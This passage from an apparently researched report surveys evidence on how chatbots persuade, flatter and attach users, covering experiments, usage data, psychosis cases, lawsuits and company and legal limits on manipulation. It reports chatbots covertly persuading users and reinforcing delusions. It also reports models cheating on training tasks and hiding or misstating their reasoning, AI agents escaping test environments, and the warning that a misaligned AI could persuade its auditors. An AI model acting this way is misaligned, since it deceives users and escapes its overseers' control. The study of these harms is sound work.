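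Changing a survey answer costs people nothing, so the same team also tested whether they would give money away. Participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a chat on a neutral subject, while professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. In experiments with 14,779 people, reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that AI increased the share of people who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. They found no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour. A safety test that measures only opinions could therefore miss a system that is good at getting people to act.

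Most of the change wore off. In the experiment with the debaters, 2,782 participants responded to a follow-up five to ten months later. The models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

### Persuasion in ordinary use

People in these experiments had agreed to discuss a set topic, unlike somebody who asks a chatbot for a recipe. To get closer to everyday use, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states. After a month of ordinary use, one group's chatbot spent eight weeks covertly arguing against each person's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever there was an opening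 in the conversation. The other participants had an unmodified chatbot, and some had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from zero. A single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers estimate that on a yes-or-no vote, the covert version would have shifted the result by one percentage point and the open version by 21.

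The covert chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features that nudged everyone towards economics. Its users also found it more biased and were less willing to keep using it. This is the most reassuring result in the field, and it should lower estimates of what a company could achieve by secretly changing a chatbot's instructions. However, the researchers kept their instructions restrained, and participants knew they were in a study.

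Warnings may not help much once a chatbot has a chance to persuade someone. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, a 2026 experiment on shopping with chatbots, the researchers labelled some products "Sponsored" and told participants beforehand that the chatbot would promote those products. Even so, 55.5% of participants chose a sponsored product, only slightly fewer than without the warning. But Velez and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which a short lesson about AI gave people some protection against political persuasion.

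### Flattery and judgement

Users bring up their personal troubles without prompting, and chatbots tend to take their side, which researchers call sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then had 800 Americans discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a flattering chatbot or a non-flattering one.

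After eight exchanges, people who had talked with the flattering chatbot felt more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two experiments where 1,605 people read replies about imagined conflicts. In one of these, telling participants that a person rather than an AI had written the reply made no difference to the effect. People trusted the flattering model more and were keener to use it again.

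Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do after one conversation, and people may still apologise once they have calmed down. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Participants discussed personal matters every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no chatbot. Those with the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. The flattering chatbot's users also became almost as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family.

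The difference in satisfaction is small. The flattered group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group and showed no less intellectual humility. Still, this is the closest result in these experiments to what Possuelo saw after contact, when people lost confidence in their own ways of living. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a similar result in medicine, where patients randomly given access to a chatbot were less satisfied with their care and less inclined to follow their doctor's advice. That could be harmful or sensible, depending on how good the advice was.

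### Attachment over four weeks

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Some participants typed, while others talked to a version with a neutral or an expressive voice, and the conversation topics also varied. On average, participants ended the month very slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less with other people. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes.

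The heaviest users were lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, but this is only a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk and lonely people may talk for longer. At the same level of use, participants randomly assigned to speak with the chatbot became slightly less dependent on it than those assigned to type, by roughly 0.1 points on a five-point scale.

To test the chatbot's manner directly, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, altered the inner workings of an open model. They found a direction in its internal activity that corresponded to seeking a relationship with the user, and added it at different strengths:

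h′ = h + λv

Here h is the model's normal activity, v is the direction, and λ runs from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm). For four weeks, 2,028 UK adults talked with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

The warmer versions were at first 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but this lead shrank to 4 points by the twentieth session. The gap in attachment grew instead. Users of the warmer versions reported 6 points more sadness when conversations ended and a stronger desire for AI companionship in future. Their emotional and social health was no better than that of people who used the colder versions. Attachment was strongest at moderate warmth, around λ = 0.5, while the warmest version put people off. The typical model released in 2025 scored about 0.3 on this scale.

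Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who liked the AI less over time but wanted it more, a pattern they compare to the early stages of dependency. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who had a warm version of the AI instead of a cold one, and one more for every 11 when the conversations were also about personal matters. These figures describe trends in people's ratings, not diagnoses of addiction.

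Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later. Among them, a warm model had no detectable effect on the desire for AI companionship or the belief that AI is conscious. Both had risen after four weeks of use, so a one-conversation test would have missed the increases. *Tailored to you* (2026) also found a gradual change over repeated sessions. People became slightly more willing to take a chatbot's advice each time, whether or not it had personal information about them.

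Most of these findings come from comparing one kind of chatbot with another. Such comparisons measure the effects of flattery or warmth, which a developer could reduce without keeping anyone away from AI. The sertanistas, however, concluded in 1987 that contact itself was harmful. To support a similar conclusion about AI, researchers would need more trials that compare using a chatbot with not using one.

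### What people gain

Persuasion can also correct false beliefs. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, a larger effect than their own open conversation had on opinions about basic income. In an early trial from 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that the reduction still held at a follow-up two months later. Few other ways of arguing with believers in conspiracy theories have such evidence. But models can also talk people into conspiracy theories, as the researchers who tested the debaters point out, so the benefit depends on the instructions the model receives.

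The evidence on mental health is weaker. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people felt better right after talking with a warm model than with a cold one, but the advantage faded over the month. People who discussed personal matters ended with marginally worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. The political group did better than people who had only one conversation, although the researchers did not randomly assign people between those two studies.

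A general chatbot is a poor test of what a purpose-built one could do. According to *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), structured conversations with a chatbot had already produced short-term gains in well-being, but these had been measured only once, in a laboratory. The paper describes a six-week randomised trial of the app Flourish among US college students. The app's chatbot recommends coping strategies from research on well-being.

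### Capability or training

Larger models are somewhat more persuasive. Across the models in the 2025 political experiments, the extra persuasion from using more computing power in a model's initial training followed this line:

gain in points = 1.59 · log₁₀(C₂ / C₁)

C₁ and C₂ are the amounts of computing used to train two models. Ten times as much computing adds about 1.6 points, and a hundred times as much adds about 3.2. Later training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o, about the same size but given different later training by OpenAI, were 3.5 points apart.

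Training for persuasion could also make up for a model's small size. The researchers built a second model that predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade best. Choosing replies this way raised the persuasive effect of a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger version of GPT-4o. The same method added only about 0.6 points to the leading commercial models.

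The models tested became more persuasive mainly through training and instructions, rather than through more computing power. Developers use both computing power and later training to make models more capable, and later training produced the larger gains in persuasion. A far more capable AI might therefore become more persuasive as a side effect of training for something else.

Results from 2026 are mixed. The shopping experiment found no significant differences among five leading models, but Velez and colleagues found Claude Sonnet 5 more persuasive than DeepSeek V3.2 in a preliminary test, with effects of 0.82 and 0.56 standard deviations respectively.

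A single score for a model's persuasive power may be misleading. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, with a comparison group that read information cards. The model influenced people most on financial decisions and least on health. When the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics in political conversations, the share of its replies containing them rose from 8.8% to 30.3%, but the number of people who changed their minds did not rise significantly.

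The importance of speed suggests another limit. Models already write faster than people can read, so a stronger system would gain little by writing more. It would have to become more persuasive in some other way, perhaps by working out which argument would move a particular person, or by building trust over months. Personal information has done little to make models more persuasive so far, but in those experiments they had only a few facts about each person and a few minutes to use them.

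### Rare, slow and widespread effects

Average results can hide rare but serious harms. If nobody in a trial of 2,028 people was seriously harmed, researchers could conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate was below about one in 676. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million users could seriously harm nearly 150,000 of them. Researchers also monitor participants, as Kirk and colleagues did, which makes the worst outcomes less likely in a trial than outside it.

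Slow effects are just as hard to detect. The longest of these experiments, a test of covert persuasion, lasted eight weeks. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of the companion service Character.AI for about a year and linked sustained companionship to lower well-being. But it did not assign users at random, and only 439 of the original 1,182 returned. Those who dropped out may have fared better or worse than those who stayed.

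An experiment can also miss a change that reaches everyone. If chatbots altered how a whole country argued about politics, the control group would be exposed to that change too, and the two groups might look the same. The medical experiment tested for a small version of this problem by checking whether seeing patients who used chatbots led doctors to treat their other patients differently. It found no sign of this at the level of use tested.

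None of these trials involved a far more capable AI, and testing one safely would be hard because the experiment would expose people to the effects it was meant to measure. The researchers who tested the debaters warn that an AI with the wrong aims could use persuasion on its auditors. They would be among the first people to talk with it.

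## Reports and usage data from AI systems in public use

Harms too rare for experiments to detect may still show up among the hundreds of millions of people who use chatbots. Chatbot companies can search users' conversations for these harms, and doctors, courts and pollsters see some of what the companies miss. Records from these sources can show how often something happens among users, but they are much weaker evidence that AI caused it, because nobody randomly assigned people to use AI or go without it.

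### OpenAI's weekly estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated the share of ChatGPT users who showed signs of serious distress in a given week. The shares are tiny, but more than a billion people now use AI, so the last column shows how many people each share would be out of one billion.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per billion users |
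|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 700,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts) | 1.5 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.5 million |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, which works out to about 560,000 people a week with possible psychosis or mania. Some people belong in more than one row, so adding the rows would count them more than once.

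OpenAI counted signs of psychosis or mania in what people typed, which are not enough for a diagnosis. It also concedes that a search for anything this rare produces false alarms. Its post gives no error rate for its detector, so the following numbers are hypothetical. Suppose that 500 users in a million are psychotic or manic. A detector that finds 400 of them and wrongly flags three in every 10,000 of the rest will flag about 700 people. That is 0.07%, the same as OpenAI's figure, but about 300 of the 700 would be false alarms.

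The weekly share doesn't determine the yearly share either. The yearly share could be anywhere from 0.07%, if the same people show signs every week, to about 3.6%, if different people do each week.

In October 2026 OpenAI published figures on how much time teenagers spent on ChatGPT, but these did not measure distress. Teenagers averaged under 15 minutes a day, and fewer than 2% chatted for more than three hours straight, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), though that could still mean nearly 20,000 in every million. OpenAI also said that almost half of the teenagers shown a reminder to take a break paused or stopped within five minutes. The company took this as a sign that its measures were working, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026) reported. The measures may be working, but some of those teenagers would have stopped in the same five minutes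 without a reminder.

### Conversations in which users gave up their judgement

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. It estimated how often a conversation could leave someone with false beliefs about reality, replace the person's moral judgement with the AI's, or lead the person to hand the AI decisions that depend on their own values. An AI model rated each kind of risk as none, mild, moderate or severe.

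A severe risk of false beliefs was the most common of the three, appearing in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). In these conversations, Claude more often agreed with what the user already believed than made things up, which it seldom did. Users believed, for example, that relatives and government agents were conspiring against them, and they built on Claude's agreement. Cheng and colleagues tested this kind of flattery in experiments, but some of the users here were already in trouble. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis.

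Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. In 0.048% of conversations (about 720 of the 1.5 million), users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief. Some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of these beliefs. In another 0.018% (about 270), users had acted on the AI's advice or wording in ways that did not fit their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote and immediately regretted it, with remarks such as "It wasn't me."

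About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least one kind of moderate or severe risk, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use. A chatbot that people use mainly for personal matters would therefore probably have a higher overall rate than Claude.

Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would carry a severe risk of false beliefs. A single person in a long crisis could account for dozens of those conversations. The ratings are also rough. The AI rater came within one level of a human rater more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because it counts a "severe" rating as agreement even when a person would call the conversation moderate.

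### Delusions in the clinic

Psychiatrists have begun to use the term "AI psychosis" for psychotic symptoms that seem to start or get worse with chatbot use. It is not a formal diagnosis. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) reviewed patient records at a large academic medical centre to find out how common it is. The paper notes that earlier evidence consisted mostly of case reports, opinion pieces and simulations, plus one analysis from Denmark.

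Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, describes what appears to be the same study, which linked chatbots to worsening psychotic symptoms in a small fraction of mental health patients. People in their first episode of psychosis made up 61% of the cases, but this does not mean that most first-episode patients have trouble with chatbots. Records like these can miss cases because a chatbot appears in them only if the patient mentions it and someone writes it down.

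*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) is a case report on a man in his thirties who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. In excerpts from his conversations, the chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice. Shah and Morrin diagnosed a psychosis brought on by a substance, so the chatbot may have made the illness worse but was not its main cause.

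*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. Six weeks of medication had helped only a little, and by then he was spending most evenings alone with an AI chatbot. Heavy chatbot use cannot have started his delusions, because they came first, but it may have kept them going. He had also become secretive, so another possible explanation is that he was missing doses.

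Some chatbot users will develop psychosis for reasons unrelated to chatbots. Hannah Jongsma and colleagues estimated in 2019 that about 27 people in every 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder each year. At that rate, about 270,000 of a billion chatbot users would develop one each year even if chatbots caused none of the cases. Many of those people would talk to a chatbot about their delusions, and psychiatrists would see patients much like the ones in these reports.

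The messages chatbots wrote are better evidence that they can do harm. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes an analysis that found chatbots frequently reinforced delusional users' beliefs, including dangerous ones. The analysis included only users who were already delusional, so it can't show how many ordinary users become delusional. People have also described such experiences to journalists, including the woman in the title of CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*.

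### What families allege in court

The best-known lawsuits concern teenagers who died by suicide. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died in February 2024 after months of talking with chatbots on the companion service Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, alleging that its product had drawn him into an intense attachment and failed to protect him. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims go ahead because they would be legally sufficient if true. Character.AI and Google, the other main defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbots had contributed to his death.

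Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death, and that OpenAI's own software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denied responsibility that November, saying that he had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Much of both accounts could be true, since a chatbot can repeatedly recommend a helpline and still do harm in its other replies.

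Seven more suits followed in California in November 2025, four over suicides and three brought by people who said that ChatGPT had drawn them into delusions or a breakdown. Nobody seriously disputes that the people who died had used chatbots heavily, but whether they would have lived otherwise is disputed, and chat logs alone cannot settle it. Lawsuits can force a company to hand over logs that researchers never see. But they cannot show how often chatbot use leads to such harm, because they begin with the worst outcomes and leave out cases in which a chatbot talked someone out of suicide.

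### Young people and AI companions

Gallup and the Boston Children's Digital Wellness Lab surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between May and August 2026, according to *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026). Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. About 93% had a close in-person friend, so most of those with an AI companion must have had a human friend too. Even if every friendless person had an AI companion, that would account for only 7 of the 33 percentage points. (The 93% is a median across countries, so this is only approximate.)

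Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Lonely people may turn to AI for company, AI may take up time they would otherwise spend with friends, or something else may lead to both. In the same survey, young people with comfortable household finances, a safe home and a good relationship with a parent or other carer rated their lives 3.4 points higher on a 10-point scale than those without these things. Feeling unsafe at home, for example, may make a teenager both lonely and more likely to talk to an AI. Gallup questioned each person only once, so it cannot tell whether the loneliness or the AI companion came first, and its researchers say they cannot determine the cause.

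In 14 of the countries, Gallup used non-random online samples, which may overrepresent people who spend a lot of time online.

Other surveys give similar figures for companionship. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) describes a survey by the Christian youth organisation Young Life in which more than a third of adolescents and young adults in 11 countries said they had an AI companion. Most of that group found it easier to confide in the companion than in some friends or relatives. According to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026), 27% of American adults who use the internet have significant emotional or social involvement with AI.

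That is 180 times OpenAI's 0.15% for emotional attachment. The two figures are compatible because Elon asked people about involvement of any kind, whereas OpenAI looked for signs that attachment to ChatGPT was displacing a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. People can therefore make the problem look large or small by choosing which definition to use.

### What the figures miss

None of these sources has a comparison group of similar people who have never used AI. The figures on deaths after contact also lack a comparison group of similar people who were not contacted. Where AI use is common, people who avoid it probably differ from users in age, work and outlook, and they still read AI-written text and talk with people who use AI. Comparing psychosis rates before and after chatbots arrived would avoid some of these problems, but much else happened in the same years, including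 a pandemic, that could also have affected those rates.

The nearest substitute is asking users to stop using AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. The longer break left people slightly less lonely than the shorter one. Most participants had used AI mainly for practical tasks, so even people who never treat AI as a friend may lose some human company by using it.

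The companies also control the most important numbers. OpenAI defined distress, ran the detector and graded its own progress, reporting that unsatisfactory replies had fallen by 65% to 80%. The clinicians it worked with agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI warns that future figures may not be comparable, so a later drop could reflect a new definition. Outsiders cannot easily check any of this, partly because the conversations are rightly private.

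Tests by outsiders can produce less favorable results. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes testers discussing suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, without any parent receiving an alert. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to activate after accounts are linked, and that most of the tests had probably finished by then. Common Sense Media, which published the results, answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts came only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, as 凤凰网 reported. Even if OpenAI's explanation is correct, a parent who linked the accounts during a crisis might not receive an alert that day.

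A company also may not know what is in its own data. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review.

Slow changes are the hardest to find because the people affected may see nothing wrong. Most of the Claude users who had adopted distorted beliefs kept them, and Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed case of a user whose moral judgements had shifted away from their own values. They warn against taking this as good news, because their method depended on the user expressing regret in the same conversation. Someone whose values have drifted towards a chatbot's may feel only that the chatbot gives good advice.

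Users also gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with a moderate or severe risk than to the average conversation. The share of rated conversations with such a risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though the kind of people leaving ratings may have changed. A company that relied on complaints would therefore hear little about this harm, and one that trained its models on short-term approval could make it worse. Researchers would have to follow the same people for years to detect a gradual loss of judgement, but Anthropic examined single conversations and OpenAI counted users one week at a time.

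## Limits already placed on interaction with AI

By December 2026, companies and governments had set several limits that kept some people away from some AI systems, without waiting for long-term studies of users. Most of these limits respond to harm that has already happened, such as a teenager's suicide, or to the damage a model could do to computer systems. Few exist because long conversations with a capable model might change a person.

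| Limit | Who is kept from what | Main ground | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | The public, from models still under test | Observed failures and unknown behaviour | The developer, with some outside assessors |
| Company thresholds for manipulation | The public, from models that could manipulate people on a large scale | Possible misuse | The developer |
| EU ban on manipulative AI | Anyone in the EU, from AI that distorts people's decisions | Actual or likely significant harm | National authorities |
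| California's companion-chatbot law | Mainly minors, from sexual content and long unbroken sessions | Known harm | Courts, when injured users sue |
| China's rules on human-like AI | Minors, from virtual partners and relatives | Known harm and fear of dependence | Internet regulators |
| Character.AI's age limit | Under-18s, from open-ended chat | Known harm and unknown effects | The company |
| Advice to use chatbots less | Anyone who follows it, from chatbots in general | Mostly unknown effects | Nobody |

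### Models the public cannot use yet

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages for the company's most capable models: research, use by its own staff, and release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, when it needed more time to meet the company's standards.

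Moving a model to staff use is a large step. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that employees then use the model for real work, with access to the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. Before that stage, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can catch it when it does not. Before public release, the company runs more tests, reviews the alerts from staff use and, for the most capable models, brings in outside testers. None of the tests in the newspaper's account measures how daily work with the model affects employees, although they are the first people to try it.

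OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in ways that the existing tests had not covered, so OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, improved its monitoring and then restored limited use. OpenAI took this as support for releasing models in steps. Releasing in steps is a reasonable way to catch failures that show up in what a model does, but the monitoring would not detect a slow change in an employee's judgement.

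OpenAI also limits some abilities to vetted users. Security specialists get stronger help with cyber defence through a programme called Daybreak, and researchers get stronger help with biology through one called Rosalind. These limits are meant to keep attackers from using the abilities, rather than to address any effect the model has on its users.

Many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic doubt that their companies' strongest models will ever be safe to release, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources. Both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, though none yet far surpasses people in virtually every field. Staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some think training should stop altogether.

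Their fears are mainly about control. The models find ways to cheat on their training tasks, and the most advanced ones have hidden their reasoning or given false accounts of it. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". If that is right, a tester's report that such a model is safe would be less reliable.

Anthropic replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The company said its responsibility begins in training and includes how its own staff use a model, and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. Internal use exposes fewer people, but it concentrates the exposure on a few thousand employees who may use the model all day and whose decisions affect everyone else.

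Some insiders would keep the strongest models inside AI companies and let outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. This already happens to some extent. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. Other mathematicians can read those proofs, so at least in mathematics, the public can get some of the benefit without talking to the models.

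### Who checks the developers

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may review the decision to move a model to the next stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. In November 2026 the company announced its first "embedded assessors" in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They come from the outside organisations Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

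In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". They got much less, according to critics in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them without prior approval.

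OpenAI replied that there are no standards for such assessments yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. The restriction matters here because changes in how staff think and work would appear first in their conversations with each other.

The law gives outsiders some power over developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. In November, California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which the company's AI agents had escaped test environments, EconoTimes reported. A state can evidently sue a developer over what its models do, but suing over their effects on the people who talk with them would be harder, since no framework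 sets a standard for those effects.

### Company thresholds for manipulation

Google DeepMind comes closest to such a standard. It added harmful manipulation to the dangers for which it sets a "critical capability level", a level of ability at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards (Google DeepMind, 2025). Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the level for manipulation if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably follow. Google calls this level exploratory and expects it may change a lot.

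*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (Axios, 2025) reports that when asked what Google was doing to limit the danger of manipulation, a representative described ways of measuring it: DeepMind was tracking the ability and had developed new tests, some with human participants. Google DeepMind (2026) linked its manipulation experiments to the same threshold. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, Gemini influenced people much more on money than on health, which shows how hard such a threshold is to apply.

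The framework has three gaps that matter for people who talk with a far more capable model:

- **It covers misuse.** The threshold concerns somebody using a model to manipulate others. A model that gradually changed its users without anyone intending it would fit the definition poorly.
- **It exempts staff.** Google requires safeguards against manipulation only for external release. It says background checks and access restrictions are enough to deal with misuse by insiders, but these do nothing to protect insiders from the model.
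- **It allows for rivals' standards.** If another company has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google can count its own release as adding little risk.

Google recommends only moderate security for models that reach the manipulation level, partly because manipulation would cause harm slowly and society could defend itself. Slow harm gives people time to respond only if somebody notices it, and the usage data from Claude make it doubtful that anyone would.

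Google decides for itself whether a model has reached the level and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, considers the latest version of the framework an improvement overall but finds its governance section thin. It also objects that the framework still depends on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

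OpenAI, by contrast, stopped tracking persuasion as a danger. Its first framework, from December 2023, tracked it alongside threats such as cyberattacks, and the highest risk level for persuasion described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks only biological and chemical threats, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself.

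OpenAI gave its reasons in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). To qualify for tracking, a risk now had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. OpenAI would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a problem for society and regulators.

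These criteria fit the harm from a bioweapon better than the harm from a conversation. A slow loss of judgement is never sudden and is hard to measure, whereas the sertanistas of 1987 could count the deaths from contact. It could therefore fail two of the tests and still do serious damage. It might be irreversible, but nobody knows yet.

OpenAI added manipulation back to its published risks in May 2026, largely because of the law. It presented its new *Frontier Governance Framework* as an explanation of how it complies with California's act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (OpenAI, 2026). The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, with examples such as influence operations and election interference.

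OpenAI has defined three tiers of danger for each of the other risks but none for manipulation. It describes its approach as exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand. Monitoring can catch a propaganda campaign run from hundreds of accounts but is less likely to catch one person slowly giving up their own judgement. Without a tier, OpenAI also has no stated point at which it would keep a persuasive model from the public.

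In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its main framework again, this time because a new model, Astra, had come close to the critical level for cyberattacks (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

### Laws on manipulative and companion AI

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since 2 February 2025. The ban covers systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability, or social or economic circumstances. Companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

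The ban on manipulative techniques applies only when a system materially distorts someone's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The system must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The distortion need not be the system's purpose, which makes the law broader than Google's threshold. But an authority has no case if it can only say that a chatbot's effects are unknown, so the law offers little protection against a new kind of model until there is evidence of probable harm.

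National authorities enforce the ban, and anyone can complain to them, though the victims of successful manipulation are unlikely to.

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. If a reasonable person could be misled, operators must make clear that the chatbot is an AI. They must also have a procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts. For users they know to be minors, operators must take steps to prevent sexually explicit material and give reminders at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

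Few teenagers will see that last reminder if they behave like OpenAI's users, who rarely chat for three hours without stopping. The suicides that prompted the law followed months of conversation, which could have been spread over many shorter sessions. People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

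New York's similar law, in force since November 2025, requires that adults, too, be reminded that the chatbot is not human. The state's attorney general enforces it.

In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and interact with users emotionally. The draft would require services to remind users of the time after two hours of continuous use, and would bar companies from designing products to replace social contact or make people dependent. Large services would have to submit safety assessments to regulators. The final measures, which took effect on 15 July 2026, also bar companies from offering minors virtual partners or relatives.

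The Chinese rules address dependence, including in adults, whereas California's law concentrates on suicide and sexual content. They also make a regulator, rather than injured users, responsible for checking compliance. However, the government that enforces them also controls what chatbots may say about politics, so the rules may protect people from a company's influence but not from the government's.

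### Keeping minors away altogether

Some regulators and companies have tried to limit interaction with AI by age. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion service Replika to stop processing Italian users' data. It said a chatbot that intervened in people's moods could increase the risks for minors and emotionally fragile people. It acted because it thought harm was likely, without waiting for proof that Replika had injured anyone. The legal ground was unlawful use of personal data, and in 2025 the authority fined Replika's developer €5 million.

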